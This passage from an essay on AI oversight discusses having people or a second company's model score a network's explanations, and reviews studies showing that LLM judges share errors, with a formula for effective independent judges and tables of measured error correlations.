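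Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes doubts that text could teach a person to predict how proteins fold. Her alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But a false note that calls a snow detector a husky detector could fit the training photos perfectly. To catch the error, people would have to notice from the network's structure that fur and ears played no role. The counterexamples from work on latent knowledge are more extreme, because they involve explanations that contain no familiar concepts.

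Richard Ngo, in a comment on the post, objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, let alone to a long list of connected claims. Barnes replied that no available prior is better than that of people with AI assistance, because they could adopt the network's prior if they considered it better. That makes the human prior the best choice by people's own standards, but not necessarily calibrated.

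### A second network as scorer

Developers can also have a different company's model score the explanations. This takes both the prior and the likelihood away from the first network, but it corrects only the errors that the second doesn't share. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard formula gives their worth in independent models:

independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

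Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. On 400 pairs of answers with known verdicts, they found:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
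| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the first row made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If three scorers had errors of 2 nats in their log odds, correlated as strongly as these judges' errors, averaging their scores would reduce the error to 1.7 nats, compared with 1.2 if the errors were independent. Independence alone isn't enough, since in the last row adding weaker judges made the panel more diverse but less accurate than the best three.

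*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) included a task closer to scoring explanations, in which models choose the better of two explanations for a short story's events. Nine older models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the best single model. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as shared errors.

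Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

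Measuring shared errors takes more care when models give probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' older models on 568 questions. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for all the models. Two perfect forecasters who both give a batch a 26% chance of failing would have identical errors whether or not it fails, so the correlation overstates how many mistakes the models have in common.

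Choosing less similar models may help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to compress another's. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the least similar pairs as among the most similar.

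None of these studies isolates shared training data as the cause, but Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why it would produce shared errors. Retraining from a different random start can fix errors caused by chance in the training process, but errors caused by gaps in the data generally require more data. Suppose damp flour causes one in 100 failed batches, and several networks learn from the same log of 300 failed batches and their causes. The log has a 4.9% chance of containing no case of damp flour, and then none of the networks can learn about it from the log, however many there are. Doubling the log to 600 batches reduces that chance to 0.24%.
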